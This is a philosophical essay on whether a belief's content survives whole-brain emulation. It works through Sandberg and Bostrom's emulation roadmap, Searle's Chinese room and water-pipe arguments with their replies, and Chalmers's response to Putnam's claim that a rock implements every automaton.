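# Whether Mental Content Survives Whole-Brain Emulation and a Change of Physical Substrate

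## Brain emulation, mental content and Searle's claim

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. It interests philosophers because it would separate a brain's activity from the living tissue that has always carried it out. Suppose a woman believes that her sister lives in Lisbon. Technicians scan her brain and run the model, and when they ask where the sister lives, the model outputs "Lisbon". Some state in the computer now plays the role that the belief played in the woman's brain, and the question is what would make it the same belief.

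The correct reply doesn't settle whether the emulation has a belief. An address-book file on the same computer could also supply the word "Lisbon", and hardly anyone thinks the file believes anything. The emulation is a better candidate for having beliefs because it would also ask after the sister if it heard about an earthquake in Portugal, but a sceptic can answer that this is only more behaviour. The dispute is over what else a state needs to be about a sister and a city.

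### What a belief is about

Philosophers call the aboutness of mental states intentionality, a term with no special connection to acting on purpose. As Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality*, a person can have a belief about an iceberg, but the iceberg itself isn't about anything. What a mental state is about is its intentional content, or content for short. If a woman believes that her sister lives in Lisbon, the content of her belief is that her sister lives in Lisbon. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, counts beliefs, desires and intentions as having content, but not anxiety or depression with no particular object.

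Two words or thoughts can have the same reference, meaning that they pick out the same thing in the world, but differ in content. Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that her sister lives in Lisbon without believing that she lives in the capital of Portugal. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, reports that most philosophers think that words or thoughts with the same content must have the same reference, though some followers of Noam Chomsky doubt that words have reference at all. If the majority is right, and the emulation's "Lisbon" thoughts pick out some other place, then their content has changed, even if they are otherwise like the original person's.

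Speaks also separates what makes a state a belief from what gives it its content. After emulation, a state might still be a belief, guiding what the emulation says and plans, but be about something else. Philosophers disagree about what fixes content, and candidates include a state's causes, the period in which the thinker learned it and its biological function.

The address-book entry is also about the sister, in a way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pictures, signposts and words seem to get their aboutness from the minds that produce them. This is called derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right. Speaks sets out one account of how words get their aboutness, in which a speaker means something by intending her audience to form a belief, and a word means what people in a community use it to mean. Critics object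 that people also use words in private thought, where there is no audience, but most philosophers still expect some explanation of this kind to succeed. The woman's belief has original intentionality, and a large part of the dispute is over whether the emulation's state does too.

A process's substrate is the physical material in which it occurs, which is neurons for the woman and silicon chips for the emulation. Realisation, or implementation, is the relation between an abstract program and a physical system that runs it. One program can have many realisations, as a chess program can run on a phone or a laptop. Functionalists think mental states resemble programs in this respect. For them, a state is a belief because of its causes, effects and relations to other states, whatever material it occurs in. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, gives the intuition behind this view. If a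 state did not arise from perception, did not combine with motives to produce behaviour and never served as a premise in reasoning, it would be hard to call it a belief. That makes this causal role necessary for belief. Functionalists also need the claim that the role is sufficient, and the case for emulation rests on that claim.

### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the reference text for the proposal, is a technical report that followed a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the method they think most likely, technicians destroy the brain by chemically fixing it, cutting it up and imaging the pieces under a microscope. The consensus at the workshop was that the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces the cells, identifies their types and synapses, estimates how each part behaves, and stores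 the resulting model in a database. Another program runs the model forward in time.

An emulated brain also needs something to sense and act on. Sandberg and Bostrom add a body simulator, which turns motor signals into movement and sends sensory signals back, and an environment simulator, which supplies the surroundings. Alternatively, they suggest giving the emulation a robot body in the physical world. Some arrangement like these is essential if the emulation runs for long, because people deprived of sensation or movement appear to develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

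In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the inner causal steps that lead to them. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, and I its input. The next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and the output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t), rule of change F and output rule G. The model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within a small tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the brain. Brains are probably chaotic, so small initial differences would grow and no model could meet this standard strictly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.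 Such an emulation would do something the woman could have done, though perhaps not what she would have done.

Under this definition, a model can be made of any material, as a functionalist would want. The sister matters only as a source of inputs, and a model could satisfy the definition whether or not its inputs ever came from her.

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, likens emulation to what the philosopher Hilary Putnam called functional isomorphism, a matching between the states of two systems that preserves their functional relations. An electronic computer could be functionally isomorphic to a machine of cogs, or to clerks working with pencil and paper. Shores then treats the two systems as black boxes, alike as long as the same inputs yield the same outputs. This criterion is too weak, because Putnam's definition and the 2008 report both require inner states to match as well.

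Sandberg and Bostrom grade success in levels. The last column below applies each level to the woman's belief.

| Level | Requirement | The belief about Lisbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a, 1b, 2 | A parts list, a complete scan, and a database joining the two | Whatever stored the belief is somewhere in the data |
| 3 | Basic activity typical of brains, such as slow-wave sleep or waking | No sign of it yet |
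| 4 | The full range of human behaviour and learning | The emulation could learn where somebody lives |
| 5 | Activity more like this brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills | It answers "Lisbon" |
| 6a | Acceptance in a social role, such as a job | At the limit, the sister telephones and notices nothing odd |
| 6b | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had | Thinking of the sister feels as it used to |
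| 6c | Continuation of the original person | The woman has reason to care about the emulation's future as her own |

They concentrate on levels 1 to 5 because they consider the sixth group poorly understood and hard to test, and they say it is not obvious whether success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve the rest. The table has no separate row for mental content. Level 5 covers memories as they show up in activity and behaviour, and level 6b covers experience, so an emulation could, on the face of it, pass both even if its thoughts were about the wrong city.

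The boldest assumption in Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which they call non-organicism, is that people could copy a brain part by part without understanding it as a whole. Modellers need a database of the low-level parts and the local rules for how they change from moment to moment. If rhythms across large groups of neurons matter for thought and arise from the cells, a correct model of the cells will produce those rhythms even if nobody knew to look for them. Modellers still need some wider understanding to tell which data matter and to check the result.

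Todd Feinberg argues that recognising one's grandmother involves many layers of neurons working together, with none of them in charge. If he is right, Shores suggests, modellers may have to understand the brain's higher levels of organisation before they can copy them. This doesn't seem to follow, because a model that copies every relevant cell and interaction also copies how the cells work together. Shores's objection would hold only if the whole system influenced its parts in ways that the rules governing individual cells and their interactions leave out.

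The more serious worry is the level of detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some level, finer structure stops making a difference, much as one can model a computer's logic without modelling its electric currents. They accept that emulation is infeasible if brains, like turbulent fluids, have no such level. Most participants at the workshop put the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside the cells. Mandelbaum argues that it is much less clear how to achieve emulation if the mind depends on neurochemistry that a connectome (a map of neurons and their connections) omits.

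If the assumptions hold, nobody on the project needs to know which cells held the belief about Lisbon. A clerk who types "Lisbon" into an address book gives the entry its meaning, but no programmer gives a meaning to the matching state of the emulation. That state might have original intentionality, or it might be about nothing until somebody interprets it. It might also inherit its meaning from the person whose brain was emulated, as a photocopied letter inherits its meaning from the person who wrote the original, even if the person at the copier couldn't read the language.

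### What Searle claimed

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, gave the best-known argument that running the right program cannot supply original intentionality. He did not claim that only neurons can think, though it is easy to read him that way. In Searle (1990), *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he complained that the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had misread him as denying that computers might think.

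He starts by granting that programs are independent of their hardware. A program, he says, has no essential physical properties and can run on any material able to carry it, including a contraption of beer cans and wire that windmills drive. This is the first premise of his case against the program as a mind:

- Programs are formal. Their rules identify symbols by shape alone.
- Minds have contents.
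- Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.
- So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle's argument depends mainly on the third premise, which he supports with the Chinese room. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, alone in a room with batches of Chinese characters and English instructions for matching some with others by shape. People outside pass in questions, and by following the instructions he passes back answers that a native speaker might have given. He is running the program but understands no Chinese. If running the program doesn't give him an understanding of Chinese, he argues, it can't give one to a computer that has only the program to go on. The obvious reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle responds by having the man memorise the instructions and do everything in his head,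 so that no part of the system is outside him. A defender of the system can still insist that the memorised program makes up a second subject within the man. Searle replies that this subject would know only which shapes follow which, whereas the man's English-speaking side knows that the word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. He adds that the only ground for crediting the second subject with understanding is that it runs a program and gives the right answers, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute. He also thinks the same reasoning would imply that stomachs and livers understand, since one can also describe a stomach as processing information.

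Searle then adds that brains cause minds. He concludes that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, where "causal powers" means whatever physical features of brains produce mental states. He compares this to an electric engine, which must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast but needn't share its mechanism. His argument therefore doesn't rule out other materials. He calls it "up for grabs" whether people could create thinking systems artificially, and mentions silicon chips and vacuum tubes as possible materials. In 1980 he allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and called this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry.

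Searle even agrees that a digital computer can think, since a brain counts as one under some description, but he denies that anything thinks *solely* because it runs a program. He also does not object to brain simulation as such. He readily imagines a model of chemical action in the hypothalamus that is accurate to the last synapse, and his argument does not rule out an emulation at level 5.

His view has the odd consequence that two machines might run the woman's emulation in exactly the same steps, yet only one of them might have thoughts, because of a physical difference that the program doesn't specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 2010 passage in which he says more generally that saying two systems run the same program specifies nothing physical about them, so it leaves out the specific powers of the brain.

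The weak point in Searle's argument is that he never identifies those causal powers. He says that science is largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states. Yet in 1980 he was sure that stones, toilet paper and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff for intentionality, and it is hard to see how he could know this about water pipes while leaving silicon open. Sandberg and Bostrom also use "causal" in a different sense than Searle does. They want to reproduce a pattern of causes, meaning which states lead to which others. Searle means a physical thing's capacity to produce a certain effect, as a stomach produces digestion, and he thinks the whole pattern can exist without the effect. A functionalist will reply that belief, unlike digestion, is just the pattern of causes.

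### Four questions about the emulation

Searle's argument is about whether the woman's emulation has any content at all. Its conclusion is only that, if the emulation has original content, the program alone does not explain why.

Even if the emulation has thoughts of its own, their content might differ from the original's, so that they are about something other than the sister and Lisbon. Someone who thinks content depends on a thinker's history or surroundings can reject Searle's argument entirely and still doubt that the belief survived the procedure unchanged.

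Whether the emulation is conscious may be a separate question from whether its mental states are about anything. Phenomenal consciousness is experience as it feels to the one who has it, and a person can feel anxious about nothing in particular. Mandelbaum finds a functionalist account reasonable for belief but much more tenuous for the experience of seeing green, so one could accept that the emulation has beliefs and remain unsure whether it feels anything.

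Mandelbaum separates the question of whether an emulation would be the same person as the original from whether a copied brain would have a mind, and notes that a project to create artificial intelligence could succeed without preserving anybody. The woman and her sister's husband both believe that the sister lives in Lisbon, but they are different people, so sharing one belief isn't enough for identity. Whether sharing every belief, memory and character trait would be enough is a further question. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for two kinds of success, in which the emulation is either numerically the same person as the original or only a surviving continuer of her.

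## A brain simulated with water pipes

Searle devised the Chinese room in response to a much simpler kind of program than a brain emulation. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written software that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is badly burned, it could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. It used general information about restaurants that the programmers had supplied. In the thought experiment, Searle imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese characters. Unknown to him, they are this kind of background information, a story and some questions. He also imagines answering questions about English stories. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English ones.

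A defender of emulation can fairly object that a program containing some facts about restaurants is nothing like a brain. Searle had heard this objection at Berkeley and MIT, and he called it the brain simulator reply. Suppose a program copies the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker while she reads a story and answers questions about it. Proponents of the reply argue that anyone who denies that this machine understands the story should also deny that the Chinese speaker does, because the two do not differ at the level of the synapses. They were essentially describing whole-brain emulation, 28 years before Sandberg and Bostrom's report.

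Searle first remarks that this reply is odd coming from AI researchers, since they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. His remark may embarrass some AI researchers, but people who want to copy a particular brain never had that hope.

In his main answer, Searle has the man operate an elaborate set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives in Chinese, the man looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close. Once he has turned them, a Chinese answer comes out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it obvious that the pipes don't either. If someone suggests that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle replies that the man could in principle learn the whole layout and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, and he still wouldn't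 understand a word. Searle concludes that the program simulates the wrong things about the brain, because it copies the formal structure of the firings, meaning which ones follow which, but not the brain's ability to produce states that are about something.

Someone could also arrange the pipes to match the brain of the woman whose sister lives in Lisbon. If someone asked where the sister lives, the system would eventually output "Lisbon", but on Searle's view it would contain no belief about the sister.

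### The argument in steps

Searle doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain emulation is a program that copies the formal structure of a brain's neuron firings.
2. Any program that can run on a computer can also run on a man working a set of water pipes.
3. A man and pipes running the emulation of a Chinese speaker would not understand Chinese.
4. If running a program were enough for understanding, everything that ran it would understand.
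5. So running the emulation is not enough for understanding Chinese.
6. If one machine running the program has a physical property that another machine running it lacks, that property is no part of the program.
7. So if an emulation on some computer did understand Chinese, this would be due to the computer's physical properties and not to the program alone.

Searle's argument uses the same premise that makes uploading look possible, that programs are independent of hardware. In a review for The New York Review of Books, he quotes defenders of the idea that the mind is software, "independent of any particular physical embodiment". If the program is independent of its hardware, he can replace silicon with water pipes and still have the same program. His opponents could reply that silicon has electrical properties that the pipes lack and that these make the difference. Searle argues that such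 properties are irrelevant to the program, because the same program can always run on something without them. His opponents must either accept that the pipes understand Chinese or give up the claim that the program is enough for understanding.

But step 6 covers only properties that some realisations have and others lack. All realisations of the emulation share a causal pattern in which states that match neuron firings cause further states in the right order. The variety of possible hardware doesn't rule out that understanding is this shared pattern. To rule that out, Searle needs step 3, the claim that the pipes wouldn't understand.

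The other premises are fairly secure. Step 4 only spells out what "enough" means. Step 1 fits Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation. Step 2 is fine in principle, though it would take absurdly long in practice. *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) estimates that the human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with an average of more than 10³ connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections. A man who turned one valve a second would need about three million years to turn each valve once. If each round covered a millisecond of brain activity, one second of thought would take him about three billion years.

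Searle can say that speed doesn't matter, since a slow thinker is still a thinker. But people judge step 3 by picturing a man with only a few taps.

### The man and the mind he runs

According to the systems reply, the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and still not understand Chinese. This assumes that if he doesn't understand it, no part of him can. That doesn't follow as it stands, because a man's brain weighs three pounds even though the man doesn't. Searle would have to show that understanding, unlike weight, can't belong to a part of a person without belonging to the person.

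Some critics of the Chinese Room argument give what philosophers call the virtual minds reply, which Okoro describes in *Does the Chinese Room Thought Experiment disprove true AI and mind uploading?*, a page on the website of a brain-emulation foundation. On this reply, running the program might create a new subject who understands Chinese and who is neither the man nor the system as a whole. The man's honest report that he understands nothing would then be evidence only about himself, and it would leave open whether running the program creates any understanding of Chinese.

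David Cole tries to make this less strange with a thought experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and fully aware of what it does, including squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it incredible that their activity added up to somebody who understands English, but it does. Even if they thought only in Chinese, it wouldn't follow that Cole did. The man at the valves is like one of these neurons, or all of them in turn, so we have no reason to expect him to notice a mind that his work produced.

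Searle's objection that a second subject would know only which shapes follow which works well against Schank's program, which had only sentences about restaurants to work with, but it is less convincing against the pipes. They simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker who has eaten hamburgers, and some of their states match the brain states in which she remembers the taste or recognises a hamburger in a photograph. Those pipe states may still be about nothing, but if the objection is that they merely follow one another, the same is true of her neuron firings. Searle has to say that her firings do something more because of the brain's causal powers, and that argument doesn't depend on the man's ignorance of Chinese.

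In 1990 Searle added another argument. Suppose the man in the room decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while an onlooker takes them for stock market predictions. Searle thinks this shows that the symbols have no meaning of their own. However, a patient onlooker could also read the Chinese speaker's neuron firings as chess moves, and the speaker would still be thinking about hamburgers. The possibility of other readings shows that onlookers don't give a system original intentionality, but it leaves open whether the system has any.

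This leaves step 3 with little support beyond the feeling that it would be ridiculous for the pipes to understand Chinese, though it doesn't prove that they do.

### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the original room doesn't understand Chinese, but they object to his general principle that manipulating symbols by shape can never be enough for meaning. They think this principle begs the question, because it is almost the same as the conclusion that programs aren't enough for minds.

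They illustrate the mistake with a parallel argument about light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Imagine a critic who asks him to wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory this sends out electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black, so the critic concludes that moving forces around can't produce light. The critic is wrong because the magnet moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce waves that human eyes can detect. Maxwell could truthfully insist that the room contains a very feeble kind of light, but in the 1860s people would have laughed at him. He would have done better to reply that the experiment is not evidence about light either way, and that only research could settle the matter.

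Searle had also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall of English speakers who each do the work of a node in a neural network. Churchland and Churchland calculate that a fair copy of a brain, with one person for each neuron and one child for each synapse, would need the populations of more than 10,000 earths. If somebody assembled it, they say, the result might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and the default assumption should be that it would think. They don't claim to know that it would, because their theory of how brains work might be wrong.

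Searle replies that the analogy with light fails. Electromagnetic waves are physical and have physical effects, so there was something for research to discover. He says formal symbols have no effect except to cause the next step of a running program. He allows that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, just as brains have mental features that their parts lack. But he thinks the computation couldn't produce these features, since one man working alone could carry out the same computation.

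The light example weakens Searle's case, but it doesn't show that pipes can think. It shows that someone can look at a scaled-down, slowed-down version of a process, see nothing of the expected kind, and draw the wrong conclusion about the process. An observer could make the same error about the water pipes, which have a delay of three million years per round. Searle's remaining defence is that he already knows formal symbols lack the relevant powers, so he isn't relying on how the scene looks.

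### Causes in a running program

Formal symbols do lack causal powers if they are abstract objects, like numbers. A program printed on paper doesn't do anything. But the woman's emulation is a process in a machine, and it uses electricity and gives off heat.

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, builds this into his definition of running a program. A physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Suppose the program has a rule that state S with input I leads to state S′. Then, whenever the machine is in a physical state that corresponds to S and receives an input that corresponds to I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state that corresponds to S′. For a complex program, the overall state has many components, and Chalmers suggests that each should correspond to a separate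 physical region of the system. A running emulation has real causes and effects under this definition, and so do the pipes, where the state of one valve affects another by way of the man. (Searle came to doubt that running a program is an objective physical fact at all, which is a separate argument.)

The definition also raises a problem for the step in which the man memorises the pipes. He would have to keep track of 10¹⁴ connections using a brain that has about that many and also has to produce his own thoughts. If his brain doesn't hold a separate physical state for each valve, then by Chalmers's standard he may no longer be running the emulation, and his not understanding Chinese wouldn't count against it. If his brain does hold all those states, he is so unlike any actual person that it's hard to say what is going on in his mind.

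Searle replies that either the program is abstract and has no causal powers, or the discussion is about the physics of the machine, which his opponents consider irrelevant. He grants that his computers give off heat and a hum, and that logic doesn't rule out their giving off consciousness too, but this would be a fact about the hardware.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that what matters is a pattern of causes. Such a pattern is physical, because it exists only where some things make other things happen, but it doesn't depend on any one material, because silicon and water pipes can both have it. A functionalist can therefore say that this pattern is what matters without believing that abstract symbols do anything or that silicon is special. Searle calls the formal structure of the brain's activity a mere "shadow" of the real thing, but that description fits a list of neuron firings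 better than it fits a machine in which one event causes the next.

### Which powers does the brain have?

Searle needs the brain to have some causal power beyond this pattern. Churchland and Churchland point out that he can't be asking a machine to have all of the brain's causal powers, since these include the power to smell bad when rotting. He must mean the ones relevant to thought, but the two sides disagree about which ones those are. In his 1980 abstract, Searle calls the requirement of equal powers trivial, so it can't be used to determine which machines qualify.

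Searle gives the example of thirst. Certain kinds of thirst arise when a peptide called angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus and triggers particular neuron firings. He takes this as a sign that mental states depend on specific biochemistry. But the peptide also signals that the body needs water, so an experimenter who removes it removes both the chemical and the signal. Such evidence can't show whether thirst depends on that chemical or only on something that does the same job.

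Against Searle, Churchland and Churchland cite an artificial retina that Carver Mead and his colleagues at Caltech built from electronic circuits and modelled on a cat's. It used no neurochemicals, but its output was very similar to a real retina's. Churchland and Churchland admit that it doesn't see anything, because it has no brain to send its output to. Mead's retina shows that a different material can perform some of the nervous system's functions, which Searle never denied, but it doesn't show that performing such functions is all there is to having thoughts.

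Whitmer's *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain* defends Searle and tries to define "causal powers" more precisely. On his reading, a device has the brain's powers if its parts interact electrically in a way analogous to how the brain's parts interact. This would include silicon parts that take over the work of neurons, but exclude a program that only represents what such parts do, for instance with an equation relating input impulses to output impulses. He quotes Searle as saying that a simulation at a low enough level to reproduce the causes, and not merely describe them, will also reproduce the effects.

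That is a large concession, and it's not clear on which side of the line an emulation falls. A textbook equation only describes a neuron, but in a running emulation, the stored value for a firing neuron changes other stored values. The machine therefore reproduces at least the pattern of causes, though it may not reproduce the way those causes are connected. A neuron acts on its neighbour across a synapse, whereas in an ordinary computer a processor reads one value and then updates another, much as the man reads his instructions and turns a valve. This difference may matter to thought. If it does, engineers could supply the missing power by changing the machine's layout, without any biochemistry. Zenon Pylyshyn pressed Searle on the same point in a 1980 commentary by imagining chips that replace a speaker's neurons a few at a time.

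Searle more or less accepts that no test of behaviour could reveal the missing power. He considers a robot whose computer brain is programmed with all the synapses of a human brain and which behaves just like a person. He agrees that it would be rational, and even irresistible, to credit this robot with thoughts as long as nobody knew anything more about it. He would change his mind on learning that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. But neuroscientists may one day account for human behaviour by neuron firings alone, and Searle wouldn't take that as a reason to doubt that people have thoughts. The unidentified causal powers are his only reason for treating the two explanations differently.

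### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle's argument draws much of its appeal from comparisons with other simulations. A computer model of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and nobody expects a model of photosynthesis to produce sugar. In 1990 Searle added that you can't digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. He thinks people make an exception for the mind because they are still dualists of a kind, who see the mind as separate from the physical brain.

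Some processes do seem to really happen when they are simulated, though. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives the actual sum of two numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a chess program that Alan Turing wrote for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and doesn't need to know that they are about chess. It raises the question of whether a computer running such a program plays chess or only simulates playing it, though in either case the opponent can really lose.

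It is open to dispute whether even calculation survives simulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on the view Searle calls weak AI, which treats computers only as tools for studying the mind, a computer's calculation is merely "as-if" calculation. But Searle writes that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". A program that simulated the adding machine would presumably have those capacities too. If so, simulation is sometimes duplication, and the comparison with simulated rainstorms doesn't help to answer whether understanding is more like adding or more like digesting.

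Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if it persists through every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Flying is not one, because an aeroplane could keep its internal organisation while standing on the ground. Digestion isn't either, because if metal parts gradually replaced the stomach's parts and kept the same pattern of interaction, the stomach would at some point stop breaking down food. He proposes that a simulation with the same organisation as the original will duplicate its invariant properties and only simulate the rest.

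Chalmers argues that belief is an invariant because a state's causal role makes it a belief. He makes an exception for any content that depends on the thinker's surroundings, so the pipes could have a belief that plays the right role and still be wrong about Lisbon, or out of touch with it. The weakness of his argument is that it assumes a functionalist account of belief, which Searle rejects. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, sides with Searle and puts thinking in the same class as heating. A computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace, but heat is a physical effect that the computation doesn't produce. He suggests that people find thinking easier to imagine in a computer only because nobody except the thinker can observe it. That may explain why people are tempted to credit computers with thought, but it also means that Harnad can't test his claim about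 thinking by observation, as he could test whether a simulated furnace heats a house.

### Machines with the right powers

Searle's critics at Berkeley also argued that engineers will eventually be able to build devices with whatever causal processes turn out to be essential to thought, and that those devices will think. Searle called this the many mansions reply. His only objection was that it changes the subject. He was attacking the precise claim that thinking is nothing but computation, and the reply redefines artificial intelligence as anything artificial that produces thought.

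Searle's objection is fair against the theory that running the right program is enough for a mind, but an uploading project doesn't need that theory. The woman who hopes to go on having thoughts about her sister can agree that the program isn't enough, as long as the machine has whatever else is needed. Searle allows that such a machine is possible, saying that if you can "exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects". But he can't tell her how to choose one, because a machine with the brain's causal powers and one that only ran the program would both answer "Lisbon" and say they were thinking of her sister.

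## A wall that runs a program

In the water-pipe argument, Searle assumed that the pipes run the emulation and questioned only whether they understand Chinese. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he questioned whether anything runs a program in its own right. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

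In that case the wall also runs the emulation of the woman whose sister lives in Lisbon. Anyone who thinks that running the emulation is enough to have her beliefs must say that the wall has them. The wall would also run an emulation of somebody who believes the same sister lives in Oslo, so it would have that belief too. Hardly anyone will accept this. Either running a program isn't enough for belief, or the wall doesn't really run all these programs.

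### Symbols and physics

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computer as a machine that rewrites 0s and 1s according to instructions. A home computer physically contains voltages, which engineers treat as 0s and 1s, but other things would do as well. Searle cites Ned Block's example of logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese. Defenders of the computer model of the mind compare this to making a carburettor from either brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which is why nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. He thinks an object only needs states to which somebody can assign 0s and 1s to be a computer, and that every object has such states.

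Searle concludes that an object's physics alone never makes it a computer. He compares this with chairs: an explorer might find rocks shaped like chairs, but they function as chairs only for people who use or regard them as chairs. Similarly, he allows that his own brain might turn out to contain a pattern that matches a text editor, but he thinks the pattern would count as computation only if somebody interpreted it that way.

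Searle says that this argument is separate from the Chinese room and that he should have seen it ten years earlier. He had used the room to argue that a program's symbols have no meaning of their own, and he now argues that physical objects have no symbols of their own. Even if his critics could show that a system of pipes understands Chinese, he would still ask what makes it true that the pipes are running this program and not another. Searle does think a program is at work when the man operates the valves, because the man consciously follows the instructions, while a machine only behaves as if it did.

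If Searle is right, running a program can't give a system original intentionality. A machine would run the woman's emulation only because observers interpreted it that way. Any content that came from running it would therefore depend on them, much as the meaning of an address-book entry depends on the people who use it. The observers' own thoughts couldn't get their content by computation either, because someone would then have to interpret their brains. Searle raises the same problem for theories of vision on which the brain computes a description of the scene. He asks who reads the description, and objects that the theories tacitly assume a little man in the head.

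### Putnam's rock

Searle didn't say which molecules in the wall correspond to which parts of WordStar, but Hilary Putnam had given a method for finding such correspondences two years earlier, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the method at length and criticises it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object exposed to its surroundings runs every such machine, at least if the machine has no inputs or outputs.

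Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and each always leads to the other. If it starts in A, it goes A, B, A, B. Now divide four minutes of a rock's existence into four stages, s₁ to s₄. Putnam argues that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly, so the four stages have no states in common. Let "A" mean that the rock is in s₁ or s₃, and let "B" mean that it is in s₂ or s₄. The rock then goes A, B, A, B, as the machine does. The last column of the table shows that the same rock can also "run" a machine that cycles through three states.

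| Minute | Stage of the rock | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | C |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | A |

Putnam accepts that relabelling can't give an object the right inputs and outputs, so a rock still can't answer questions. But he argues that any system with the right inputs and outputs also has the right inner states, because someone can label whatever happens inside it to match. This would erase Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulating a brain and emulating it. A machine that answered as the woman would, by any method, would count as going through her inner steps too. Putnam concludes that functionalism would turn into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

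### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. To run the two-state machine, the rock would have to be such that whenever it was in an A state, it would go into a B state. If someone had heated the rock at 12:01, it might have gone from s₁ into a state that has no label. A larger machine's rule also covers states that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's labels leave these out. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he did but wouldn't think. He doesn't rely on the objection that "in s₁ or s₃" is an artificial kind of state, because he sees no objective line between natural and artificial states that would rule it out.

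Chalmers then finds a way around his own objection. If the rock contains a clock that advances whatever happens around it, and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it, it has enough reliable states to match every transition of any automaton without inputs, including transitions that never occur. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Adding inputs and outputs helps only partly, because if a system has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, its inner states can match those of any automaton with the same outward behaviour. For example, if such a system always outputs zero, it would run a program that tests whether numbers are prime and outputs zero whatever it finds.

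To avoid this result, Chalmers turns to automata whose states have parts, which he calls combinatorial state automata. A network of three neurons, X, Y and Z, shows the difference. Each neuron is on or off, so the network has eight joint states. At each step, X comes on if Z was on, Y comes on if X was on, and Z comes on if X and Y were both on. A neuron goes off if its condition is not met. In the table, 110 means that X and Y are on and Z is off.

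| State now | Next state | Putnam-style label on the rock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 011 | s₁ |
| 011 | 100 | s₂ |
| 100 | 010 | s₃ |
| 010 | 000 | s₄ |
| 000 | 000 | none |
| 001 | 100 | none |
| 101 | 110 | none |
| 111 | 111 | none |

In four minutes the rock can match a run of the network that starts at 110. But Chalmers requires each neuron to correspond to its own region of the system, and no piece of the rock is neuron Y. "Y is on" means only that the whole rock is in s₁, s₂ or s₄. He also requires all eight transitions to hold, including the five that never happen in this run. Switching Z on at the start would put the network in 111, where it would stay. Nobody can do the same to the rock, because it has no part they could change to switch Z on while leaving X and Y alone.

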